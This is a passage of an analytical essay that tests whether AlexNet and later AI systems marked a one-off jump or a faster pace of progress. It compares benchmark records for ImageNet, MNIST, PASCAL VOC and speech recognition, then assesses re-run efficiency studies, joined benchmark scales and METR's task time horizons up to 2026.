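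The contest also had a harder task, in which a system had to name the object and draw a box around it. AlexNet's error was 34.2% without extra data, against 50.0% for the best entry from the runner-up, Oxford. That is a wider gap in percentage points than on naming alone, and AlexNet won in 825 of the 1,000 categories. But it did not consistently beat Oxford on the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate. It found 2% of table-tennis balls and 1% of basketballs, which tend to be small in the picture. A comparison on only such objects would not have shown a jump.

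### One step or a faster pace?

Results after 2012 don't affect how far AlexNet beat the earlier trend, but they are needed to tell whether it was a single jump or a change in the rate of progress. The next table shows how much the best error fell from each contest to the next.

| Contest | Fall in points | Fall in percent | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
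| 2013 | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.1 | 47% | 28.0 |

In percentage points, the error rate fell most in 2012, by about twice the next-largest fall. As a percentage of the previous year's error, the 2012 fall ranks third, behind 2014 and 2015. On the reciprocal scale, which gives the number of images per mistake, 2012 added 2.2 and 2015 added 13, so AlexNet's step looks small beside the later ones.

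If AlexNet had been a one-off jump, like the *Great Eastern*, the error should have gone back to falling by about 9% a year, reaching 12.6% in 2015. The actual 2015 winner had an error of 3.6%. From 2011 to 2015 the error fell by an average of 39% a year, so AlexNet's 36% drop was slightly below the average for the new pace.

The change in the rate of progress had a much larger effect than the single jump. If the error had kept falling 9% a year from its 2011 level, it would have reached 3.6% in about 2033. The 2015 winner reached that level about 18 years ahead of the old logarithmic trend, although no single contest had put the record ten years ahead. The 18 years is only an illustration, because a trend through two points can't really support a forecast that long, but a search for single large steps will miss this kind of change.

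As with the superconductors, the old trend is still the fairer way to judge how unusual the result looked at the time. Krizhevsky and colleagues did hint at what was coming, writing that all their experiments suggested they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster graphics processors and bigger datasets.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports that progress continued after 2015 but more slowly. AI Impacts also had five untrained people take the test, and AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat their median error of 19%. Three years later, systems beat the 5.1% error of the better of two trained annotators whom Russakovsky and colleagues had tested. AI Impacts contrasts those three years with more than 14 years of earlier work, which suggests that progress sped up in 2012. But the earlier period is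 a poor measure of how fast error on photographs was falling before AlexNet, because it begins in 1998 with LeNet, a network known for reading handwritten digits, and the ImageNet contest did not exist until 2010.

The winning results alone can't show why progress sped up. If nearly every team switched to neural networks in 2013, then the amount of work on networks rose as the method improved, and the hardware improved too. The winning results also can't show when the faster pace began. No network won the contest before 2012, so AlexNet's place in the ImageNet record would look the same even if networks had already been improving quickly on other tests.

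## Did neural networks improve steadily before they took the lead?

A state-of-the-art curve leaves out any family of methods that is still below the record. Showing whether neural networks were already improving before 2012 takes a separate curve for each family, plotting its best result to date.

This adds one step to the method used earlier for CIFAR-10, labeling every row with its family before looking at the scores. When the two lines cross then matters less than the slope of the network line before the crossing. If that line was already falling steeply, a jump in the overall record is just the point where two fairly smooth lines meet, whereas a sudden drop in the network line itself means that neural networks improved suddenly.

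Some systems combine neural networks with conventional methods. One 2007 system for MNIST, for example, used a convolutional network to produce features and a different classifier to identify the digits. Speech researchers built many such hybrids, so part of the progress made with networks appeared in the scores of conventional systems. It is safest to leave hybrids off both lines and mark them separately.

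### MNIST: a lead that changed hands twice

The main rival to neural networks on MNIST was the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The table shows the best result to date for each method. Most rows come from *Classification datasets results*, with its missing results for 1998 and 2011 added.

| Year | Best network | Best other method |
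|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.7% | not listed |
| 2002 | 0.7% | 0.56% (support vector machine) |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 0.56% |
| 2006 | 0.39% | 0.56% |
| 2007 | 0.39% | 0.54% |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 0.54% |
| 2011 | 0.27% | 0.54% |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 0.54% |
| 2013 | 0.21% | 0.52% |

Neural networks were already ahead in 1998, lost the lead to a support vector machine in 2002, and regained it in 2003 with 16 fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. Other methods barely improved over the next eleven years, making only four fewer mistakes.

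Neural networks didn't improve steadily on MNIST either. From 2003 to 2010 their best result improved by five mistakes, about 2% a year, which is small enough to be luck. From 2010 to 2013 it improved by 14 mistakes, about 16% a year. So progress sped up around 2010 or 2011, before AlexNet, on a benchmark where networks had led for years. No single result looks like a leap. But MNIST is one easy test, error rates were already close to the floor, and each improvement was only a handful of digits.

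### PASCAL VOC: how much of the gap was outside data?

PASCAL VOC detection looks much more like a jump. The import log that Eckersley and Nasser left in their notebook lists results on the 2010 pictures in the same two tracks as Benenson's page, contest images only and any data. The best hand-engineered result in the log is 36.8 from 2010 and 40.4 from 2013. Another hand-engineered system tied the 40.4 in 2014, the year in which a network reached 53.7. (Scores are in mean average precision, where higher is better.)

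At the old rate of 1.2 points a year, the network's gain of 13.3 points would have taken eleven years. The gain took one year, so by AI Impacts' formula the network was about ten years ahead of trend, which is the threshold for a discontinuity. The trend rests on only two earlier points, so the result is not robust, but the lead is larger than AlexNet's on ImageNet.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes R-CNN, which picks out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object, runs a network with AlexNet's design on each, and scores each region for every category. An older system that used the same regions with hand-designed features scored 35.1. R-CNN scored 50.2, and 53.7 after a further step that adjusts the boxes around the objects.

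However, Girshick and colleagues first trained their network on the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs and only then on PASCAL's much smaller set. The hand-engineered record in the log's contest-only track did not use this extra data. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) measured how much the extra data helped by training the same network in several ways and testing it on the 2007 pictures. None of these scores includes the box adjustment.

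| What the network learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| PASCAL 2007 only (13,000 labelled boxes) | 40.7 |
| PASCAL 2007 and 2012 (about 37,000 boxes) | 52.3 |
| ImageNet only | 45.5 |
| ImageNet, then PASCAL 2007 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, then PASCAL 2007 and 2012 | 59.2 |

Using only contest data, the best hand-engineered systems in the log scored 43.7 in 2012 and 41.7 in 2013 on the same pictures. A network limited to the same data was therefore slightly behind. Box adjustment added three to four points in Girshick and colleagues' tests, which would bring the network about level. ImageNet training added 13.4 points, more than the network's entire 10.4-point lead over the 2012 score.

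Outside data can thus account for the entire gap, but that doesn't make the method irrelevant. A network can apply what it learned from one set of pictures to another, while hand-designed features stay the same however many photographs are available. Nobody in these comparisons gave the hand-engineered systems 1.2 million extra pictures, so the method's share of the gap is unknown.

The separate tracks also exaggerate the jump on the 2007 pictures. In the any-data track, the score rose from 29.0 in 2012 to 58.5 in 2014. But that track also allows systems trained only on contest images, and one of these, listed in the other table, scored 43.7 in 2012. Measured from that score, the rise is 14.8 points, about half as large.

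The combined record also omits DetectorNet, a neural network system that appeared at about the same time as R-CNN. It scored 30.5 on the 2007 pictures, well below the best hand-engineered systems. Agrawal and colleagues point out that it used the same network design as R-CNN. DetectorNet was trained from scratch on PASCAL's 2012 images, so its score is best compared with the 40.7 and 52.3 that Agrawal and colleagues report. The way developers fitted the network into a detector therefore made a difference of at least ten points, and the first networks on this benchmark scored both above and below the record.

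Training on outside data did not always put neural networks ahead. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports that a network trained first on ImageNet scored 79.0 on PASCAL's 2012 classification task, which tests only whether an object is present, while the leading contest entry scored 82.2. The network was ahead on only five of the 20 categories, perhaps because it had to choose a single label for pictures that often contain several objects. Unlike the detection curve, a curve for this task would show no jump in 2013.

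### Speech: twenty years below the record

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) write in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that researchers had some success in speech recognition two decades earlier with networks that had one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). The gains were too small to challenge the standard method, which used mixtures of bell curves to score how well each slice of sound fitted each speech unit. For years, researchers mainly used networks to supply extra features to those standard systems.

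The official record from those years contains mostly conventional systems. ISIP, a speech research group, lists the results of NIST's autumn 1997 evaluation of telephone speech. Among the six teams, the lowest word error rate was 35.1% on one set of calls between strangers and 44.9% overall, including harder calls. Researchers at a 1996 workshop had already tried a hybrid system with a neural network on conversations of this kind. On broadcast news, an easier task, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year.

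The first large neural gain on telephone speech came in 2011. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) cut the error rate on a set of calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. Earlier work with the same kind of network had reduced errors by 16%.

It is tempting to put the 2011 result on the end of the NIST series and read off a lead in years. Two ways of doing this give very different answers:

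- On broadcast news, the error fell by 17% from 1997 to 1998. At that pace, Seide and colleagues' gain is worth about two years of progress.
- On telephone speech, joining the 35.1% of 1997 to the 27.4% of 2011 gives a fall of 1.8% a year. At that pace, the same gain is worth about 22 years.

Neither answer is usable. The first applies the pace of improvement on news broadcasts to telephone calls. The second treats 27.4% as the record in 2011, but that figure came from the comparison system, which went through each call only once and didn't adapt to the speaker's voice. Teams in the NIST evaluations could go through calls more than once and adapt to the speaker, so the best available conventional system was probably much better, and the network's lead over it was probably smaller than a third.

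The size of the gain also varied with the test. A second paper that year, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011), reports a reduction of "as much as one third", which suggests that this was the largest of several. Hinton and colleagues reviewed five large tasks tackled by three research groups and found that deep networks did well on all of them but beat the state of the art by a large margin only on some.

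The speech record therefore supports a clear gap between methods in 2011, but it can't show whether neural networks had been catching up smoothly. Showing that would require error rates for the networks of the 1990s and 2000s on one shared test. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) adds that the basic network structures behind its record system had been known for a long time but had only recently become dominant. The networks could have been improving steadily before then, or their success could have depended on some other development.

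### How a late entry looks like a jump

AI Impacts' figures for the first nonstop transatlantic flight show how much a late entry can add to a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed the fastest ocean liner reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a nonstop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes first made that crossing in 1919, so sixteen years of progress in their speed entered the transatlantic record at once.

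For image recognition, the equivalent of range would be the ability to train on a large set of big photographs. Networks could compete on small pictures well before that. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and won several contests before AlexNet appeared:

- In August 2011 they won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, with an error of 0.54%. People made about 1.2% errors on the same pictures. The next best program, at about 1.7%, was also a convolutional network, and the best hand-engineered entry had about 3.9%.
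- In the same year they won a contest in recognising handwritten Chinese characters.
- In the spring of 2012 they won a contest in tracing the borders of nerve cells in microscope images.

The traffic sign result came 14 months before the ImageNet result. Someone who followed only ImageNet and PASCAL could have missed it and would have been surprised by AlexNet. The traffic sign contest was new, so there was no earlier trend to compare the network with, but the gap between methods was large. Cireşan's team also shrank each sign to 48 by 48 pixels, while AlexNet worked on photographs with about 22 times as many pixels.

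Speech recognition followed a similar sequence. Hinton and colleagues describe how researchers first showed that deep networks worked on TIMIT, a small speech database, and then applied the same approach to the five large tasks.

These wins show that neural networks led in some contests before they led on ImageNet. They don't show steady improvement, because a contest held once gives only one data point. The best evidence of gradual improvement comes from CIFAR-10, where the error of Cireşan's networks fell by 43% in the year to February 2012, or by only 20% counting the best single network instead of the average of eight.

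### What the missing results should look like

The late-entry explanation can be tested. If networks had been improving steadily on ImageNet-sized photographs before AlexNet reached 16.4% error, but nobody had entered them in the contest, then working backwards from 16.4% gives the error a network should have had in the earlier contests.

| | 2010 contest | 2011 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Network, if its error fell 40% a year | 45% | 27% |
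| Network, if its error fell 20% a year | 26% | 20.5% |
| Actual winner (hand-engineered) | 28.2% | 25.8% |

The 40% is the average pace of the ImageNet winners from 2012 to 2015, and the 20% is the pace of Cireşan's single networks on CIFAR-10.

If neural networks had been improving by 20% a year, they would have won the 2010 and 2011 contests, and AlexNet was at least two years late, as in the transatlantic case. If they had been improving by 40% a year, there was hardly any delay. A network would have lost badly in 2010, lost narrowly in 2011, and passed the hand-engineered trend a month or two after the 2011 contest. The record would then show a large step in 2012 because the contest took place once a year and networks were improving so quickly.

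A third possibility is that no network before 2012 would have come near 27% on these photographs, and AlexNet was a large jump over earlier neural networks. LeCun's account of eight months of tricks on top of a well-established method fits this fairly well.

Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between them:

- **Network results on large photographs from before 2012.** The labels for ImageNet's 2010 test were public, so any laboratory could have run a network on it. A result near 20% from 2011 would support late entry, and one near 27% would support a steep but steady line. A series of results stuck above 40% would support a leap.
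- **Losing contest entries.** A network that came sixth in 2010 or 2011 would be as informative as a winner. Official result lists that include every team are the place to look, since trackers usually keep only the better scores.
- **Small-benchmark results from the groups that later won.** These show whether the team had been improving before it changed tests.

Selective reporting would bias this search too. The losing networks that researchers published will tend to be the better ones, so the early network line will look higher than it was. If we found no published results for losing networks, we could conclude little about whether networks had been improving steadily.

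### Rival explanations

Faster hardware, larger datasets and more researchers could each have given neural networks a sudden lead, even without a hidden period of steady improvement beforehand. These factors could also explain why networks entered late, so they are only partly an alternative to the late-entry explanation.

The evidence that hardware drove neural network progress is strongest in speech and on MNIST. Hinton and colleagues write that neither the machines nor the learning methods of the early 1990s were adequate for training many-layered networks on a lot of data. On MNIST, networks began improving faster at about the time Cireşan's team started training on graphics processors. If hardware was the main cause, network progress should speed up at about the same date on every benchmark, large or small. MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit this prediction, but the same research group worked on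 both, and the speed-up may reflect that group's skill.

Pedestrian detection, the task of finding people in street scenes, offers a test of the data explanation. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection* (Benenson, Omran and colleagues, 2014) sorted more than 40 detectors on one benchmark by family, the procedure this section recommends. By July 2014, deep networks, decision forests (many small decision trees that vote) and models built from movable body parts had all reached a miss rate of about 37% (lower is better). Networks had improved quickly, but only enough to match the other two families.

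The detectors' results differed mostly because of their training images. One decision forest had a miss rate of 50.17% when trained on an older set of photographs and 34.81% when trained on the benchmark's own training images, a 15-point improvement with no new method. Benenson and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet reported results on this task with networks pretrained on ImageNet. This agrees with the PASCAL table, since on both tasks the networks of 2013 and 2014 roughly matched the best hand-engineered systems until they could train on a large outside dataset.

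Their review also shows a problem with drawing a separate line for each family of methods. Most of the successful pedestrian networks started from designed edge and colour features, rather than learning everything from raw pixels, and used the network to model body parts and people hidden behind other objects. If those systems were moved to the hand-engineered line, the network line would have little more than one early convolutional network, which did fairly well on older benchmarks but failed on this one.

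The number of researchers is the hardest factor to measure. Girshick and colleagues recall that convolutional networks were heavily used in the 1990s, then fell out of fashion as support vector machines rose, until AlexNet revived interest. Methods that few people work on will probably improve slowly, so the seven nearly flat years on MNIST may reflect a shortage of researchers as much as any limit of neural networks. Counting neural network papers per year on each benchmark would give a rough check. If the number of papers grew before the scores improved, the extra effort probably contributed to the speed-up. If it grew only afterwards, as the rush to neural networks after the 2012 ImageNet contest suggests, the extra researchers can explain the fast progress that followed but not the first win.

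## Can re-run systems and joined benchmarks give a firmer answer?

Published scores can't show how well neural networks handled large photographs before 2012, because trackers hold almost no scores from those years. Researchers can work around missing or mismatched scores by re-running old and new systems under the same conditions, as Grace proposed in 2013, or by putting many short-lived benchmarks on one scale to make a curve that covers more years than any single benchmark. So far they have used both methods mostly on systems from 2012 onwards.

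### The same accuracy for less computing

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much computing 16 network designs need to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the level of an AlexNet they trained themselves. They did this mostly by training modern public versions of the designs. For each design, they multiplied the operations needed to process one image by the number of images in the training set (1.28 million) and by the number of passes through that set the design needs to match AlexNet.

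The training compute required fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same years, the original Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. Five later designs each set a new record for the least compute.

| Design | Year | Passes needed | Computing saved, compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 4.3 times |
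| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 44 times |

This method avoids several problems with published scores. Every design is tested on the same images with the same target, nobody has to choose a rival for comparison, and a larger computing budget doesn't count as a better method. The unit is also easier to interpret than a percentage point of accuracy.

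The curve can't show whether AlexNet was a jump because it starts with AlexNet, the first system to reach the target. Hernandez and Brown believe AlexNet was a large advance in efficiency over earlier systems. They suggest that a new capability might represent a 100-fold gain or more, but they did not try to measure AlexNet's gain.

The curve also includes only the designs that needed the least computing. It leaves out VGG-11, a 2014 design with better final accuracy than AlexNet, because VGG-11 needed 38% more computing to reach AlexNet's level. The curve's six points give little evidence about smoothness. The computing needed fell 4.3-fold in the first two years, about 2.5-fold in the next three and fourfold in the last two.

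Some of the 44-fold gain depends on how the researchers ran the test. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for the later designs than for AlexNet, which often made those designs measure two to four times more efficient. They understood their AlexNet to have better starting weights than the original. But a higher accuracy target gave a similar rate, with the compute needed halving every 17 months.

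Re-running is easier for commercial software because old releases remain available. Grace's figures for mixed integer programming came from such a test. Robert Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi, tried successive releases on 1,892 problems using the same hardware. Hernandez and Brown replotted his results by release date instead of version number and found that speed doubled every 13 months with surprising regularity. Bixby set a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem and recorded that time for any solver that failed, which makes the early versions look faster than they were and the total gain look smaller.

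### How to join 38 benchmarks

Most benchmarks for language models are too easy within a few years, or even months, so none of them covers a long period. Overlaps make it possible to connect them. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's two scores link A to C. Ho and colleagues did this for many tests at once, in five steps:

1. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.
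2. They gave each model *m* an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
3. They fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Without this, adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.
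4. A program then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together made the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values.
5. They plotted the abilities against the models' release dates.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had an estimated ability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 had 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gap of ten percentage points. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and the same slope, it predicts 26% and 50%. The joined scale is useful because the same difference in ability can produce a small gap in scores on one test and a large gap on another.

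The method uses dates only in the last step, so it doesn't assume that progress is smooth. The best models' ability nevertheless rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 a year.

### Would the method notice an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with a known acceleration. They simulated a series of models whose ability rose steadily until a chosen date and faster after it, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose at a constant rate. They turned these into noisy scores, gave the fitting program only the scores, and fitted two joined straight lines to the abilities of the best models, with the program choosing the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

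When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

On the real data, the program put the bend in April 2024. Before then, ability rose by 0.352 a year. Afterward it rose by 0.689 a year, 1.95 times as fast and just under the researchers' threshold of two. Given the false alarms, steady progress with some noise could fairly often produce a bend of this size, so the test alone is weak evidence of a change. The test is also designed only to find a change of pace, and its two joined lines would poorly fit a single model far ahead of its time followed by a return to the old rate.

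The joined scale has further weaknesses. It gives each model a single ability score, although Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, maintains a version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used Anthropic's own variant of the index to ask whether Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, broke the trend. Their baseline was the rise between two earlier Claude models, 16.4 points a year. Mythos improved at 2.66 times that rate when measured from Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, and at 3.29 times that rate when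 measured from Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier. So researchers using a joined scale still have to choose a comparison trend, and this one rests on a single interval, like the trend before AlexNet.

The choice of models can also determine whether progress looks like a one-off jump or a change of pace. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself), writes that Anthropic's progress on the index can be read as a single step at Mythos with an unchanged pace otherwise if only public models are counted. That reading fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are added, and the data then show an acceleration of about 1.9 times. Missing early networks could similarly make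 a change of pace in the ImageNet record look like a one-off jump.

### One set of tasks, several growth curves

METR's series comes closest to testing old and new systems under the same conditions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR timed skilled people on many of the tasks and estimated the time for the rest. It then had each AI system attempt the tasks and fitted a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The system's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

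Even here, most of the old systems did not get a second test. In January 2026 METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks but re-ran only 14 of 33 systems. Some were no longer publicly available, GPT-2 and GPT-3 needed different software to use the tools, and others had never been near the frontier. METR therefore attached the old values for the systems before 2023 to the new ones. The change of suite affected the time it took for the horizon to double:

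| Trend starts in | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older systems not re-run) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both suites show faster growth in recent years, which gives some support to the bend in April 2024. But the larger suite makes the growth look more sudden. Its estimated horizons are 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, although the models had not changed.

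*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) showed that METR's data, which METR describes as growing exponentially, also fit an S-shaped curve that speeds up, passes an inflection point and then levels off. Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to METR's 15 leading systems up to November 2025 and estimated the inflection point at June 6, 2025, already in the past. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

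That comparison is less decisive than it looks because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, predicting 7 for a system whose horizon is 3.5 adds about 12 to the squared error, while predicting 150 for one at 162 adds 144, so the S-curve mostly had to match the last few systems. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is far larger than the second. Their curve also has three adjustable parameters to METR's two, and they tested it on the same data they fitted it to. They acknowledge these limits and offer their analysis as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal.

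New data have since ruled out the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading horizons around June 2025 were 94 and 109 minutes, so an inflection point then implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and it now estimates that model's horizon at about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues' main model is harder to reject. It multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for the step-by-step reasoning that companies began training into models in 2024. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off. By then METR's tasks were too easy to separate the two forecasts. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also rejects S-curves in general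 because, before growth has visibly slowed, small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's newest update, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. That counts against a plateau, at least for tasks whose results a computer can check. The systems did worse where success took judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November, argues that OpenAI's figures for real work inside the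 company grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest.

### How firm are the points themselves?

A horizon also depends on how METR turns task results into a number. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reported that reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine learning tasks. If horizons double every 89 days, that drop equals only about two months of progress, so when growth is this fast, even a big error in one score moves a result only slightly ahead of or behind the trend.

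The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the LessWrong forum, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

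Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading systems crossed that easy range quickly. On the larger suite, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about 60. Part of the apparent speed-up since 2024 may therefore come from the uneven scale.

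### Could either method reach back to 1998–2012?

The test data are the easiest part of a re-run to obtain, because researchers still have the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 images and the 2010 ImageNet test set with its labels. The contest entries are harder to recover. ImageNet's results pages list the teams' error rates and short descriptions of their methods, but these don't give enough detail to rebuild an entry that combined several kinds of hand-designed features.

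It is unclear how many of the original programs still run. Yadav and Bottou successfully rebuilt LeNet-5, a design from 1998, and Musgrave and colleagues did the same with the older image-matching methods they tested, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not rebuild most of the much newer recommenders they tried.

The computing would cost very little. Hernandez and Brown list AlexNet's training at 266.1 teraflop/s-days (one is a trillion operations a second for a day), but the unit appears to be wrong. The numbers printed beside it multiply to about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 2.7 × 10¹⁷ with the usual allowance for the backward pass that adjusts the weights. That is about three teraflop/s-days, and the error doesn't affect the 44-fold ratio. A processor that sustains ten trillion operations a second would finish the training in about seven and a half hours. Within a year of the launch of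 DawnBench, a contest in low-cost training, an entrant had trained an ImageNet network much more accurate than AlexNet for $12.60. At that price, training 20 old designs with 50 trial settings each would cost about $13,000.

Researchers' time would cost far more, and they would have to decide how much modern knowledge to allow. Training a 2003 network with today's starting weights and learning-rate schedules would show what the design could have done, while following the 2003 recipe would show what its makers would probably have got. Running both would help separate the effects of better designs from those of better training.

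Re-runs also need a rule for the computing budget. If hardware efficiency doubled every two years, AlexNet's training run of less than a week would have taken about two years on equivalent machines in 1998. A re-run that ignored this would credit researchers in 1998 with a network they could not have trained. Capping each re-run at the computing a laboratory could afford in the year being simulated, and repeating it without the cap, would show how much of the gain came from hardware.

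Joining the published benchmarks would not work for these years. The 24 pre-2012 results in the EFF tables cover only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If each result came from a different system, the model would have 24 abilities, three difficulties and three slopes. Fixing two of these values would leave 28 unknowns to estimate from 24 scores, whereas Ho and colleagues had about five scores per unknown.

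Re-runs could supply the missing overlap. Ten rebuilt systems, each tested on four benchmarks, would give 40 scores to estimate 16 unknowns. The fit could not compare predicted and actual scores in plain percentages, as Ho and colleagues do, because the whole MNIST record from 1998 to 2013, a gain of half a percentage point, would barely count. It would also need to replace their single ability number with at least two for each system, one for small simple images and one for large photographs. Networks led on handwritten digits for years before they led on photographs, and a single number would blur that difference.
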